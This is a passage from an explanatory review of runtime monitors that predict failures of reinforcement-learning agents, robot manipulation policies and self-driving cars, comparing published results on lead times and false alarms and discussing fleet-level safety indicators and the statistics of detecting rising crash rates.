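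Zolfagharian and colleagues tested the monitor on 1,000 new episodes of each of three simulated tasks. In Cart-Pole, the pole-balancing task, an episode counts as unsafe if the cart strays too far from the centre. In Mountain-Car, a weak car has to rock its way up a hill without crossing the left border. In Highway Driving, a car on a three-lane road has to keep up its speed without colliding.

| Task | Unsafe episodes used in training | Violations predicted | False alarms in safe episodes | Average steps left at the alarm |
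|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 215 of 2,200 | 99 of 99 | 11 of 901 | 105 (71%) |
| Mountain-Car | 279 of 2,200 | 132 of 132 | 2 of 868 | 74 (77%) |
| Highway Driving | 222 of 4,000 | 40 of 59 | 46 of 941 | 3 (45%) |

The team concludes that SMARLA can predict violations about halfway through an episode, roughly when its accuracy levelled off. In the two simpler tasks, the first alarm usually came earlier. In the highway task, the halfway point was an average of three steps before the collision, and sometimes only one.

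The highway results are also weaker in other ways. The monitor missed almost a third of the collisions, and more than half of its alarms were false. Sounding an alarm only once the lower end of the interval passed 50% removed every false alarm in Cart-Pole, but only cut them from 46 to 38 on the highway. The driving agent observes other vehicles only within a certain range, and its Q-values can't reflect a car it hasn't detected, which may be part of the problem. Counting how often an episode visited each group improved accuracy late in the episode, but raised false alarms to 67.

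The experiments don't show how much the Q-values contribute. A monitor that tracked only the cart's position and speed might do just as well in Cart-Pole, and Zolfagharian and colleagues did not compare SMARLA with one. They also tested SMARLA under the same conditions that produced its training data, so the results apply to a healthy agent that sometimes fails. An agent that is worn or has been moved to a new setting could produce patterns absent from the forest's training data.

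SMARLA works only for agents that choose from a fixed set of actions and have Q-values that a monitor can read. It also needs recorded failures, which is its main practical limit. If a car failed on 1 in 10,000 test trips, collecting 215 failures would take more than two million trips. Retraining the policy would change its Q-values, so SMARLA would then need a new set of failures. Simulation makes it practical to run that many trips, provided that the simulated failures resemble real ones.

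### Can a monitor learn from successes alone?

Robot manipulation provides the best evidence on whether recorded failures are worth the effort of collecting them. Many manipulation robots learned by imitation and have no Q-values, so a monitor has to estimate the risk of failure another way.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, argue that failures are too varied to collect. When one of their policies tried to place a square on a peg, it sometimes dropped the square early or late, left it tilted, or never picked it up. A classifier trained on some of these failures might miss the rest. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, reports that developers often discard failed attempts or label them only coarsely.

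Xu and colleagues' monitor learns only from successful attempts. Its alarm threshold varies during the task because reaching for an object and gripping it normally produce different anomaly scores. Their best-performing anomaly score, logpZO, uses a network that converts familiar observations into numbers that follow a bell curve around zero, while unfamiliar observations tend to land far from it. Another score, RND, comes from a network trained to copy the outputs of a second, random network, which it does well only on familiar data.

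The team measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged as failures. Guessing gives 50%. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use whichever score did best in each case, and an operator would have to choose one in advance. *RAFAIL* (2026), which also learns from successes but tracks the relationships between objects, reached 73.4% on three real-robot tasks, compared with 65.2% for the next best method.

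The monitor was less reliable in new conditions. When Xu and colleagues gave a robot a towel that was crumpled or an unfamiliar colour, a monitor with thresholds set in ordinary conditions often flagged most attempts, including successful ones. Those successes tended to be slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

Success-only monitors also depend on correct labels. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) studies attempts that a robot's automatic check wrongly recorded as successes. Joint measurements revealed almost all such errors when the robot had to transfer an object, but reliably detecting failed insertions also required camera images. A threshold set from successes alone can limit false alarms, but *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* points out that engineers also need failed attempts to guarantee a limit on missed failures.

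### What ReAP's comparison found

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of monitor on the same recorded attempts. Its own monitor learns from successes and failures and has two parts. A detector estimates the risk from the current camera images. A predictor takes the movements that the policy proposes, forecasts the detector's internal representation after those movements, and estimates the risk from that forecast. Either part can raise the alarm.

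The four policies in the simulated tests (OpenVLA, π0, π0.5 and Fast-WAM) are general-purpose robot policies rather than standard reinforcement learning agents with Q-values. Liu and colleagues don't describe how the policies' developers trained them, but Xu and colleagues discuss OpenVLA under imitation learning. The tasks included putting groceries in a basket, pressing an alarm clock and stacking bowls. The policies succeeded in 48% to 80% of attempts.

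The next table averages the published results over the four policies. The alarm time is the share of a failed attempt that had passed before the alarm, with a missed failure counted as 100%. Time-weighted accuracy is like balanced accuracy but gives more credit for early alarms.

| Monitor | Learns from failures? | Balanced accuracy | Alarm time | Time-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | No | 73% | 56% | 63% |
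| logpZO | No | 68% | 65% | 59% |
| FIPER | No | 77% | 60% | 61% |
| SAFE-MLP | Yes | 70% | 59% | 63% |
| SAFE-LSTM | Yes | 66% | 70% | 59% |
| ReAP | Yes | 80% | 40% | 71% |

Learning from failures clearly did not by itself give a monitor an advantage. RND, which uses only successes, had a higher balanced accuracy than either version of SAFE, a monitor that learns from failures and reads the policy's internal representation. FIPER, which combines unfamiliar observations with uncertainty about actions, came within three points of ReAP. ReAP's main advantage was raising alarms much earlier.

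How engineers label the failures helps to explain this. Liu and colleagues labelled successful attempts with a risk of 0 throughout and failed ones with a risk that rose steadily from 0 to 1. They also retrained SAFE with these labels instead of its usual ones, which mark every moment of a failed attempt as a failure. With the usual labels, SAFE-MLP had a balanced accuracy of 79.7% on OpenVLA, above ReAP's 77.0%, but its average alarm time was 92.5%. With the rising labels, its average alarm time fell to 64% and its balanced accuracy to 68.7%.

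ReAP's early alarms included false ones. At one setting, it caught 62 of 75 failed OpenVLA attempts but also raised alarms in 21 of 75 successful ones (28%). Each of its two parts had a nominal false alarm rate of 15%, but the combined rate was higher because either part could raise the alarm. With π0, ReAP caught 51 of 60 failures and raised only 3 false alarms in 90 successful attempts.

ReAP's alarms for OpenVLA came an average of about 43 steps before the failure began, in failed attempts lasting 535 steps. This lead time is approximate because a separate AI model estimated when each failure began. The average also leaves out failures that ReAP missed, and a monitor with so many false alarms will sometimes be early by luck.

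ReAP's advantage nearly disappeared on unfamiliar tasks. When Liu and colleagues trained the monitors on seven tasks and tested them on three others, balanced accuracy was 67.7% for ReAP and 66.1% for RND, a difference well within the variation between training runs. This supports Xu and colleagues' concern that a monitor may learn only the failures in its training data.

On a real robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes, ReAP averaged 80.4% over 40 test attempts per task, compared with 75.4% for SAFE-MLP and 69.3% for RND. The policy took 67 milliseconds to propose its movements, and ReAP's predictor added 14. The detector took about 10 milliseconds and could run without waiting for the policy. STAC, which samples many possible movements and checks whether successive plans agree, took 224 milliseconds, including the policy's computation.

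Failures are worth recording when they are common and future failures are likely to resemble them. A robot that drops half its cubes produces enough examples within a few dozen attempts. Developers of a car that rarely crashes have to rely more on simulated failures or on monitors that learn from successes.

### Machines that report their own competence

The monitors so far raise an alarm during a task. A machine could also report before it starts how likely it is to succeed, so that a person can decide whether to assign it the task at all. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, call this machine self-confidence and base it on five questions:

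- Are the expected results good enough for the person assigning the task?
- Is the planning method good enough for a task of this kind?
- Do the machine's model and data match the real world?
- Does its goal match what the user wants?
- How did it do on similar tasks in the past?

A delivery robot could answer the first question by simulating its route 1,000 times. If the operator requires a score of at least 80 points and 930 simulated trips reach it, the robot can report a 93% chance of success. But if the simulation models the brakes as good, the robot will still report 93% when they are worn. Answering the third question should expose this mistake, which makes it the most important question for noticing deterioration. However, Israelsen and colleagues give detailed methods only for the first two questions and describe the other three as fundamentally difficult.

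In *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018) simulated an unmanned vehicle finding its way under different conditions and report that their measure of planning quality behaved as intended. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) cites later work that used deep reinforcement learning to extend self-assessment for autonomous vehicles. Because conditions can change during a task, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, propose that a robot reassess itself when certain events occur, so that a person can take more control if the robot's competence has dropped.

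A machine's reports of its own accuracy affect how people use it. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes experiments with a machine that used learned estimates of its own accuracy and could ask a person for help. Trust in the machine rose by about 34% in the first round and 52% in the second. In the second round, people also became less likely to rely on it too much or too little, and the team performed better. An earlier study found no such gain in trust when an image classifier only displayed the probability it assigned to its answer. The trust figures don't measure how well the machine predicted its own failures, and an inaccurate report could lead people to rely on it when they shouldn't.

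An operator can check a robot's estimates against its past trips. Of the trips it estimated had a 90% chance of success, about nine in ten should have succeeded. This check works for a robot that fails fairly often, but it is much harder for a car that estimates a 99.99% chance of a safe trip. If the true chance were 99.9%, the car would fail ten times as often as it estimated, but it would still have a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trips without a failure.

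## How many seconds of warning can a self-driving car get?

In simulators, monitors have warned of driving failures from a fraction of a second to six seconds ahead. Lead times from different experiments are hard to compare, partly because a monitor that raises more alarms will usually raise its first one earlier. A long lead time therefore means little unless the false alarm rate is also known.

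### Early monitors on a simulated track

SelfOracle, one of the early monitors for self-driving cars, uses only images from the front camera. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained an autoencoder on images from normal laps in the Udacity driving simulator. The monitor works as follows:

1. Measure the autoencoder's reconstruction error on each normal image.
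2. Fit a Gamma distribution to these errors. This is a lopsided curve for quantities that can't be negative.
3. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate and set the threshold at the error that this share of normal images would exceed.
4. In use, average the errors of the last few images, so that a single odd frame has little effect, and raise an alarm when the average passes the threshold.

In one example, the fitted curve had an average error of 0.038. Allowing false alarms on 1% of normal images puts the threshold at about 0.065.

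Stocco and Calzana ran 72 simulations, with three steering networks on three tracks in eight combinations of weather and light. The cars drove at up to 30 mph (48 km/h). SelfOracle predicted 77% of the crashes and departures from the road, with a 1% false alarm rate in normal conditions. The longest warning was six seconds. An alarm counted only if it fell in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the failure.

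Bad weather caused many more false alarms. One of the steering networks, NVIDIA's DAVE-2, turns a camera image into a steering angle. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, one version of SelfOracle caught 149 of DAVE-2's 196 failures but also raised 304 false alarms. It flagged 4% of uneventful windows in normal conditions and 13% in unusual ones, so it was partly detecting rain and darkness, which the car often handled safely.

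SelfOracle also has no information about how the steering network uses an image. ThirdEye, a later monitor, is meant to correct this with attention maps, which are heat maps showing the parts of an image that most influenced the steering. A map might highlight the lane edges on a clear road but something irrelevant in fog. ThirdEye reduces the maps to a single score, and its best version measures how much the map changes from one image to the next.

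*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared both monitors with two ways of measuring a network's uncertainty. One was Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step, and engineers normally disable it once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same image through the network many times, and uses the variance of the resulting steering angles as the uncertainty score. On a clear road, 32 runs might produce angles within one degree of each other, while in heavy snow they might differ by ten degrees.

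The other method was a deep ensemble, which measures disagreement between separately trained copies of DAVE-2. Both methods set the threshold with a fitted Gamma distribution, as SelfOracle does.

The comparison used more than 70 simulations with 265 failures. Some cars drove in severe weather, some in milder bad weather, and others in sunshine with networks that the researchers had deliberately made faulty. The table averages the results over these three groups.

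| Monitor | Failures caught 1 second ahead | 2 seconds ahead | 3 seconds ahead | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, 50 networks | 100% | 99% | 84% | 96% |
| Deep ensemble, 5 networks | 100% | 97% | 84% | 78% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 98% | 95% | 83% | 37% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% |

Averaged over the three distances, the ensemble of 50 networks caught 94% of failures, compared with 88% for ThirdEye and 79% for SelfOracle. The paper's claim of 6–15% more failures detected refers to these differences in percentage points. An ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image and an ensemble of 50 took 17.7, so either could run in real time on the test computer. ThirdEye was 105 times slower than deep ensembles.

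These lead times are impressive, but they come from an easy version of the problem, in which the networks only had to keep the car on the track at a constant speed. Grewal and colleagues also reported each monitor's results at the threshold where it performed best, which an operator could not know in advance.

The largest ensemble detected every failure three seconds ahead in severe weather, but only 70% of failures in milder weather. In a snowstorm at night, every image is unfamiliar, so a monitor may raise an alarm long before the car leaves the road. Such an alarm counts as an early warning in the test, even if it is unrelated to the bend where the car fails.

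### How much warning does a car need?

Grewal and colleagues cite earlier experiments in the same simulator in which three seconds of warning was enough to avoid a failure at 30 mph. Braking time sets a lower limit on the warning needed to stop. A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) and braking at 7 m/s² needs about two seconds to stop. After 0.7 seconds of braking, it is still moving at about 32 km/h.

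The lead time needed to avoid a stationary obstacle is shorter than the stopping time, because a braking car takes longer to reach the obstacle. At 50 km/h, an obstacle one second ahead is 13.9 metres away, and the car can stop in 13.8 metres. If *v* is the initial speed, *a* the braking rate and *L* the lead time, the speed at impact is

√(v² − 2avL)

or zero if the car stops in time. With a lead time of 0.7 seconds, the car hits the obstacle at about 27 km/h. At 100 km/h, the same lead time leaves an impact speed of about 80 km/h, and the car would need two seconds of warning to stop.

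These figures are for brakes that reach full force as soon as the alarm sounds. Each second of delay adds a second to the warning needed. If a person has to take over and needs 1.5 seconds to start braking, the minimum rises from 1 second to 2.5 at 50 km/h, and from 2 seconds to 3.5 at 100 km/h.

### Reading a driving policy's internal representation

More recent monitors deal with traffic, where danger can develop much faster than it does on an empty track. The Structured Representation Probe, from Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, looks for signs of danger inside a frozen driving policy. It works with policies whose internal representation has separate elements for other road users, the car itself and the map. Each element is a list of numbers, *x*, and the probe gives it a risk score:

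ℓ = w · x + b

The weights *w* and the constant *b* are different for road users, the car and the map. The probe then combines the scores of all *N* elements:

g = log[(e^ℓ₁ + … + e^ℓ_N) / N]

and converts *g* to a risk between 0 and 1. This formula prevents a single dangerous element from disappearing in the average. Suppose nine elements score −4 and one, a cyclist about to cross, scores 2. A plain average would give a risk of 3%, while the probe's formula gives 43%. Dividing by *N* keeps the risk from rising simply because a scene contains more elements.

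Liang and colleagues ran three driving policies in CARLA and recorded every collision, run red light, missed stop sign and departure from the route. They trained the probe to recognise frames from the last two seconds before such a failure, then tested it on 44 routes that were not in its training data. The main baseline, temporal consistency, measures how much the policy's recent plans and controls have changed.

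For the next table, the team set each threshold so that at most 5% of the other frames triggered a false alarm. The mean lead time counts a missed failure as zero and ignores alarms more than two seconds before the failure.

| Policy | Monitor | AUROC | Frames before failure flagged | Failures caught | Mean lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | Probe | 0.833 | 30% | 50% | 0.70 s |
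| DriveTransformer | Temporal consistency | 0.715 | 15% | 51% | 0.63 s |
| UniAD | Probe | 0.868 | 44% | 73% | 1.12 s |
| UniAD | Temporal consistency | 0.751 | 18% | 57% | 0.77 s |
| VAD | Probe | 0.853 | 56% | 71% | 1.23 s |
| VAD | Temporal consistency | 0.810 | 28% | 72% | 1.16 s |

On DriveTransformer, the probe had a much higher AUROC but gave only 0.07 seconds more warning and detected no more failures. Its mean warning of 0.70 seconds includes failures with no warning; the rest had about 1.4 seconds on average. A car travelling at 50 km/h can stop before hitting a stationary obstacle if it gets about 1.4 seconds of warning, but hits it at full speed if it gets none.

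The result also depends on how early an alarm can come and still count. When the team counted alarms up to three seconds ahead, DriveTransformer's mean lead time rose to 0.98 seconds with the same probe. Lead times were longer on routes where the car hit a stationary object or broke a traffic rule than on routes where it hit a moving road user.

Liang and colleagues chose the thresholds in the table on the test routes themselves, which an operator cannot do. They also fixed the thresholds in advance and tried the probe on 220 new routes. It caught 69–72% of failures with a mean lead time of 1.07–1.18 seconds, and 2.7–6.4% of safe frames triggered false alarms. On 20 routes from another benchmark, UniAD's mean lead time was only 0.73 seconds. The probe added less than 3% to each policy's computing time, so the extra computation is unlikely to be the obstacle to using it.

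### One false alarm frame per second

The simulator produces 20 frames per second, so a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate flags an average of one safe frame per second of normal driving. If the false alarms come in three-second bursts, there is one burst per minute on average. Since nearly all real driving is safe, almost every alarm at this threshold would be false.

So many false alarms also make the other results hard to interpret. Suppose a monitor flags each frame at random with a 5% chance. The last two seconds before a failure contain 40 frames, so the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. The mean lead time would be 1.17 seconds. Random alarms would beat the probe on both measures for DriveTransformer and UniAD.

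The probe is clearly better than random at recognising danger. On DriveTransformer, it flagged 30% of the frames before a failure and at most 5% of the others. But neighbouring frames look alike, so its alarms probably come in bursts, which makes any given two-second window less likely to contain an alarm than if the same number were scattered. In the published results for VAD, for example, a baseline called Task-Aware Risk flagged only 11% of the frames before failures but caught 74% of the failures, more than any other monitor.

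Raising at least one alarm before a crash is therefore a poor test of a monitor unless its alarms are rare. Operators would learn more from the number of separate false alarms per hour and the lead time at an alarm threshold that keeps this number acceptable.

### Does a monitor need to see inside the policy?

A policy's internal representation may add little useful information to what the car's speed and planned path already show. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested this with VAD, one of the policies that Liang and colleagues used. They ran VAD on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives on real roads, so it planned a path at each moment but never controlled the car. In the main test, a plan counted as a failure if it was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's path over the next three seconds.

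Advani and colleagues trained the same type of small neural network on different inputs. The network trained on 512 numbers from VAD's internal planning representation reached an AUROC of 0.868, while the one trained on 24 numbers describing the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path reached 0.924. Adding the internal representation to these 24 numbers gave 0.917, which is no detectable improvement.

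However, this definition of failure gives an advantage to a monitor with access to the planned path, because the error is calculated from that path. The definition also has little to do with crashing. Three seconds ahead, 79% of plans were more than a metre too far forward or back along the road, but only 31.5% were more than a metre off to the side. Many of these failures may just be plans to drive a little faster or slower than the human did.

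The team therefore tried other definitions. The table shows the AUROC for five of them.

| What counts as a failure | Internal representation | Motion, command and path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 m from the human's path on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| The same, or a collision the human's path avoids | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| More than 1 m to the side after 3 seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
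| Heading more than 10° from the human's | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Touching a road boundary that the human's path avoids | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The last row is a stricter test, because the 24 numbers don't include the map. The outside monitor still did slightly better than the internal one. For plans that came within a metre of another vehicle or a pedestrian, the two types of monitor scored almost the same, 0.703 and 0.705, and neither was very good.

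The high scores for heading are misleading. The navigation command alone reached 0.795, because headings differ far more often in turns than on straight roads. On sharply curved paths, where most heading errors occur, every monitor performed close to chance. A monitor can therefore score well by detecting difficult manoeuvres, even if it can't predict which of them will go wrong.

The audit also shows how much the choice of baseline matters. When a failure meant either a path error or a collision, the internal representation scored 0.844. An outside monitor scored 0.753 with the car's motion and command, and 0.815 with its path and command. If Advani and colleagues had used either of these as the only baseline, the internal representation would have appeared superior. It scored lower only when the outside monitor had motion, path and command together.

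This raises a question about the probe, because its baselines were specific risk formulas rather than a network trained on everything visible from outside. The two studies differ in other ways too:

| | Liang and colleagues | Advani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | The policy controls a car in CARLA | The policy makes plans for recorded human drives |
| Failure | A collision, broken traffic rule or departure from the route within 2 seconds | A plan that strays from the human's path or comes too close to a road edge or road user |
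| Internal data | Road users, the car and the map | Mainly VAD's planning representation |
| Outside baseline | Scores based on plans, controls and nearby traffic | A network trained on motion, command and planned path |

The probe and audit results are compatible. The probe predicted failures better than three existing monitors did in a moving simulation. The audit shows that good predictions from a policy's internals don't prove that a monitor needs access to those internals. It can't show that internals are useless for predicting crashes, because no plan in the audit caused a crash.

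One of Liang and colleagues' experiments suggests that an outside monitor might be able to provide much of the warning. On DriveTransformer, a probe that used only the representation of the car itself had a mean lead time of 0.70 seconds, the same as the full probe. Leaving that representation out reduced the share of failures caught from 50% to 31%. The representation covers the car's motion and planned manoeuvre, much of which an outside monitor could observe directly.

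To settle the question, researchers could let VAD drive in CARLA and record its internals and everything visible from outside, including detected road users and the last few planned paths. They would label each frame by whether a real failure followed within, say, three seconds. They would then train two monitors of the same type, one on the outside information alone and one on that information plus the internals. After setting both to give the same number of false alarms per hour on separate validation routes, they could compare how many seconds of warning each gives on new routes.

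If the network's internals added a useful amount of warning there, operators would have a good reason to demand access to them. Until that is shown, a monitor trained on motion, commands and planned paths is the sensible starting point, especially for an operator who can't see inside a supplier's network.

### EvoEye's four-second warnings

Some driving software is easier to observe because it consists of separate modules that exchange messages. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) is a monitor for one such system, Baidu's Apollo. It takes in the detected obstacles, their predicted paths, the car's planned path and its control commands. A small network combines the last five frames, a quarter of a second of driving, and estimates the risk of a collision within three seconds. Each estimate takes about 2.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

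Cheng and colleagues tested EvoEye in CARLA on two types of scenario. In one, other vehicles cut in or brake suddenly on a highway. In the other, Apollo has to cross a junction while other cars turn and cross in front of it. The next table gives results for whole runs, before EvoEye began the self-improvement described below. A single flagged frame counts as an alarm, and the numbers of safe runs with alarms are calculated from the published precision.

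| Scenario | False alarm target per frame | Collisions caught | Safe runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 5% | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 |
| Highway | 1% | 21 of 25 | 30 of 50 |
| Junction | 5% | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 |
| Junction | 1% | 64 of 99 | 4 of 33 |

At the 5% setting, the median lead time was 4.2 seconds on the highway and 2.8 seconds at the junction. This would be plenty of time to brake, but the monitor also raised an alarm in most runs that ended safely. Highway runs averaged about 22 seconds, or 430 frames, so a 5% rate allows around 20 false alarm frames per run.

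The median highway lead time is longer than the three-second period that EvoEye was trained to recognise, so at least half of its first alarms before a collision came on frames that Cheng and colleagues had labelled safe. Some may have been real early warnings, while others were probably false alarms that happened to precede a crash, and we can't tell from the median alone how many were of each kind.

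Requiring three flagged frames in a row barely reduced false alarms. On the highway, EvoEye still caught every collision, but the number of safe runs with an alarm fell only from 42 to 39. False alarms usually last longer than a few frames. If they were independent from one frame to the next, the requirement would have removed nearly all of them.

EvoEye was still better than the alternatives in this test. A standard warning based on time to collision, which divides the gap to another vehicle by the speed at which it is closing, gave a median of only 1.1 seconds at the junction. It also raised an alarm in every run there, safe or not. An autoencoder that used the same messages as EvoEye gave 3.7 seconds but missed 17 of the 99 collisions. EvoEye's most promising result came at the 1% setting at the junction, where it caught about two thirds of collisions and raised an alarm in only four safe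 runs. However, the published lead times are for the looser setting.

The "Evo" in EvoEye refers to how the monitor improves. A search program looks for simulated scenarios where the monitor's risk estimates are most wrong. It makes small changes to a scenario if similar ones have produced large or varied errors, and otherwise tends to try a new one. After every 20 new runs, the monitor trains on the enlarged collection of runs.

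Six hours of this raised the share of dangerous junction frames that EvoEye caught at the 1% setting from 25% to 48%. Adding random scenarios for the same length of time raised it to 42%, so most of the gain came from having more data and the rest from better targeting.

### Checking a plan against its stated reason

Some driving policies write a short explanation before they plan a path. Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, might write "Nudge left to avoid the bin" and then plan a path for the next 6.4 seconds. If the path turns right instead, a monitor may be able to catch the contradiction before the car moves.

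For *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 pairs of explanations and paths from simulated drives. People checked the explanations and found a third of them unreliable, usually because they described something that wasn't in the scene. Of the 100 paths with a reliable explanation, 26 didn't match it. Seven of these were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that did match. A mismatch is therefore a warning sign, although most mismatches are harmless.

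The monitor uses a language model to score how well the path fits the explanation, from 1 to 5, and raises an alarm at 1 or 2. On bends, the model often misjudges the fit if it has only coordinates. In one case the explanation described a nudge to the left, and the car did move 1.5 metres left relative to the centre of its lane. But the road curved right, so the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's original heading, which seemed to contradict the explanation.

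Adding the car's position in its lane helped all four language models that Yu and colleagues tried to detect mismatches, raising their F1 scores from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82. With lane positions, each model flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths, along with 18 to 38 of the 91 safe ones. An adapted version of SelfOracle flagged at most three of the nine, which suggests that the camera images usually looked normal when the plan was dangerous. Nine unsafe paths are too few for a precise comparison, and the tests excluded unreliable explanations, which a car on the road would have to identify without human help.

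Because the plan extends 6.4 seconds ahead, this check could in principle give a longer warning than a monitor that predicts crashes at most two or three seconds ahead. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the lead time before actual failures, and running a slow language model would take up much of the warning time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash typically took 3.75 seconds to judge one plan, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 52 metres. Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model that ran on the team's own hardware, took 30.5 seconds, far longer than the plan covers.

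Jev 1.14, which returns a probability for each score instead of writing text, was the only language model fast enough to check almost every new plan. It took about a tenth of a second per check, but it also raised the most false alarms, flagging 38 of the 91 safe paths. With Qwen3.5-4B, requiring two consecutive mismatches raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%. Alpamayo makes a new plan every tenth of a second, so with a fast enough language model, waiting for a second mismatch would shorten the warning only slightly.

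## How do operators notice that a whole fleet is getting worse?

An onboard monitor evaluates one car over the next few seconds. An operator with thousands of cars can also pool their records, and some faults show up only in the combined data. Suppose a driving policy makes a certain mistake once every 500,000 miles. A car that drives 50,000 miles a year would make it about once a decade. Waymo's cars were together driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a filing by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. A fleet driving that much would make the same mistake about four times a week.

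The cars in a fleet usually run the same software, so their faults are not independent. Brakes wear out one car at a time, but a bad update can reach every car within days or weeks.

### Which signals lead harm and which lag it

A lagging signal measures harm that has already happened, while a leading signal changes earlier, when a fault has caused only near misses or broken traffic rules.

| Signal | Leads or lags harm | How it can mislead |
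|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Lags | They are rare, and the count includes cars that another driver hit from behind at a red light |
| Disengagements, in which a human or the system ends automated driving | Mostly leads | A cautious test driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, and an empty car has no driver to take over |
| Calls for remote help | Leads | Fewer calls may mean a more capable car, or one that no longer detects when it needs help |
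| Hard braking | Leads | Other drivers cause some of it, and a car that misses a hazard doesn't brake |
| Short time to collision | Leads | The simple formula covers a vehicle ahead but not one crossing the car's path |
| Traffic violations | Usually leads | Many leave no record unless a camera or a police officer happens to be there |

Leading signals, such as the number of times cars brake hard, are useful only if they rise and fall with harm. An update that makes cars brake more firmly for pedestrians may raise the hard-braking count while preventing collisions. A car that has stopped recognising cyclists will brake less often, so its failures may not be flagged. People or a separate detection system should therefore review a random sample of ordinary trips as well as the flagged ones.

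Every count also needs a denominator, and even a rate per mile can change for harmless reasons. Suppose a fleet has 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2 in city centres. If it splits its miles equally between the two, its overall rate is 1.25. If the operator expands its city service until 80% of the miles are in city centres, the overall rate rises to 1.7, an increase of 36%, although no car drives worse. Comparing the current rate on each type of road with the past rate on that type removes this effect.

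A gradual software rollout allows a cleaner comparison, because old and new versions can drive in the same weather and traffic. Suppose a new release accounts for a tenth of the miles, and the fleet commits 20 traffic violations in a fortnight. If the release made no difference, the updated cars would commit about two of the 20 on average, and six or more only about 1% of the time. The comparison is fair only if both groups drive in the same places at the same times of day.

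### Safety performance indicators

Operators also have to decide in advance which numbers are unacceptable. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, addresses this with a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough, made up of claims and the evidence for them. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the drafting of the standard, has argued for tying each claim to safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is false, and any part of the safety argument that depends on it no longer holds, even if nobody has been hurt.

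This differs from an ordinary performance measure such as average trip time, which can get worse without contradicting anything in the safety case. The next table applies the idea to a car that has to stop for school buses, using claims invented for illustration.

| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Where a breach points |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a school bus with its signals on | Share of such buses missed, in a sample that people have reviewed | Perception |
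| The car stays stopped until the signals are off | Illegal passes per 10,000 encounters | Decision-making |
| Remote staff answer the car's questions correctly | Share of wrong answers in reviewed calls | Training, or the screen that staff use |
| Updates don't make the car worse near school buses | Illegal passes per encounter, new release against old | Testing before release |

Separate indicators help engineers find the cause, whereas a crash count combines all four problems in one number. That number may also stay at zero for a long time while one of the claims is false.

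A breach means that the engineers believed something untrue about their system, and they have to repair either the system or the argument. It doesn't prove that the whole fleet is dangerous. The method also works only for claims that somebody wrote down. If a safety case contains no claim about remote staff, no indicator will cover their mistakes.

### How many miles does it take to notice?

The rarer an event is, the longer an operator has to wait before its absence is informative. If events happen independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. So after *n* miles without an event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

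If a safety case allows one illegal pass in 10,000 encounters with school buses, a fleet needs 30,000 encounters without an illegal pass to support the claim that it meets that limit. US roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that a fleet has a lower rate would take about 250 million miles without a death, or almost two and a half years at two million miles a week. The operator would have replaced the software many times by then, and much of the evidence would come from policies that no longer drive the cars.

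Detecting that a crash rate has risen takes fewer miles than proving that it is low, but still many. Suppose crashes double from 1 to 2 per million miles. In a window of 10 million miles, the operator expects 10 crashes before the change and 20 after. An alarm set at 16 or more crashes has about a 5% chance of going off when nothing has changed and about an 84% chance of detecting the doubling. The table compares this window with others, each using the lowest threshold that keeps the false alarm probability at or below 5%.

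| Window | Expected crashes, before and after | Alarm at | False alarm probability | Chance of detecting the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 1 and 2 | 4 | 2% | 14% |
| 5 million miles | 5 and 10 | 10 | 3% | 54% |
| 10 million miles | 10 and 20 | 16 | 5% | 84% |
| 20 million miles | 20 and 40 | 29 | 3% | 97% |

A fleet that covers two million miles a week takes five weeks to drive ten million miles, while one that covers 50,000 miles a week takes almost four years.

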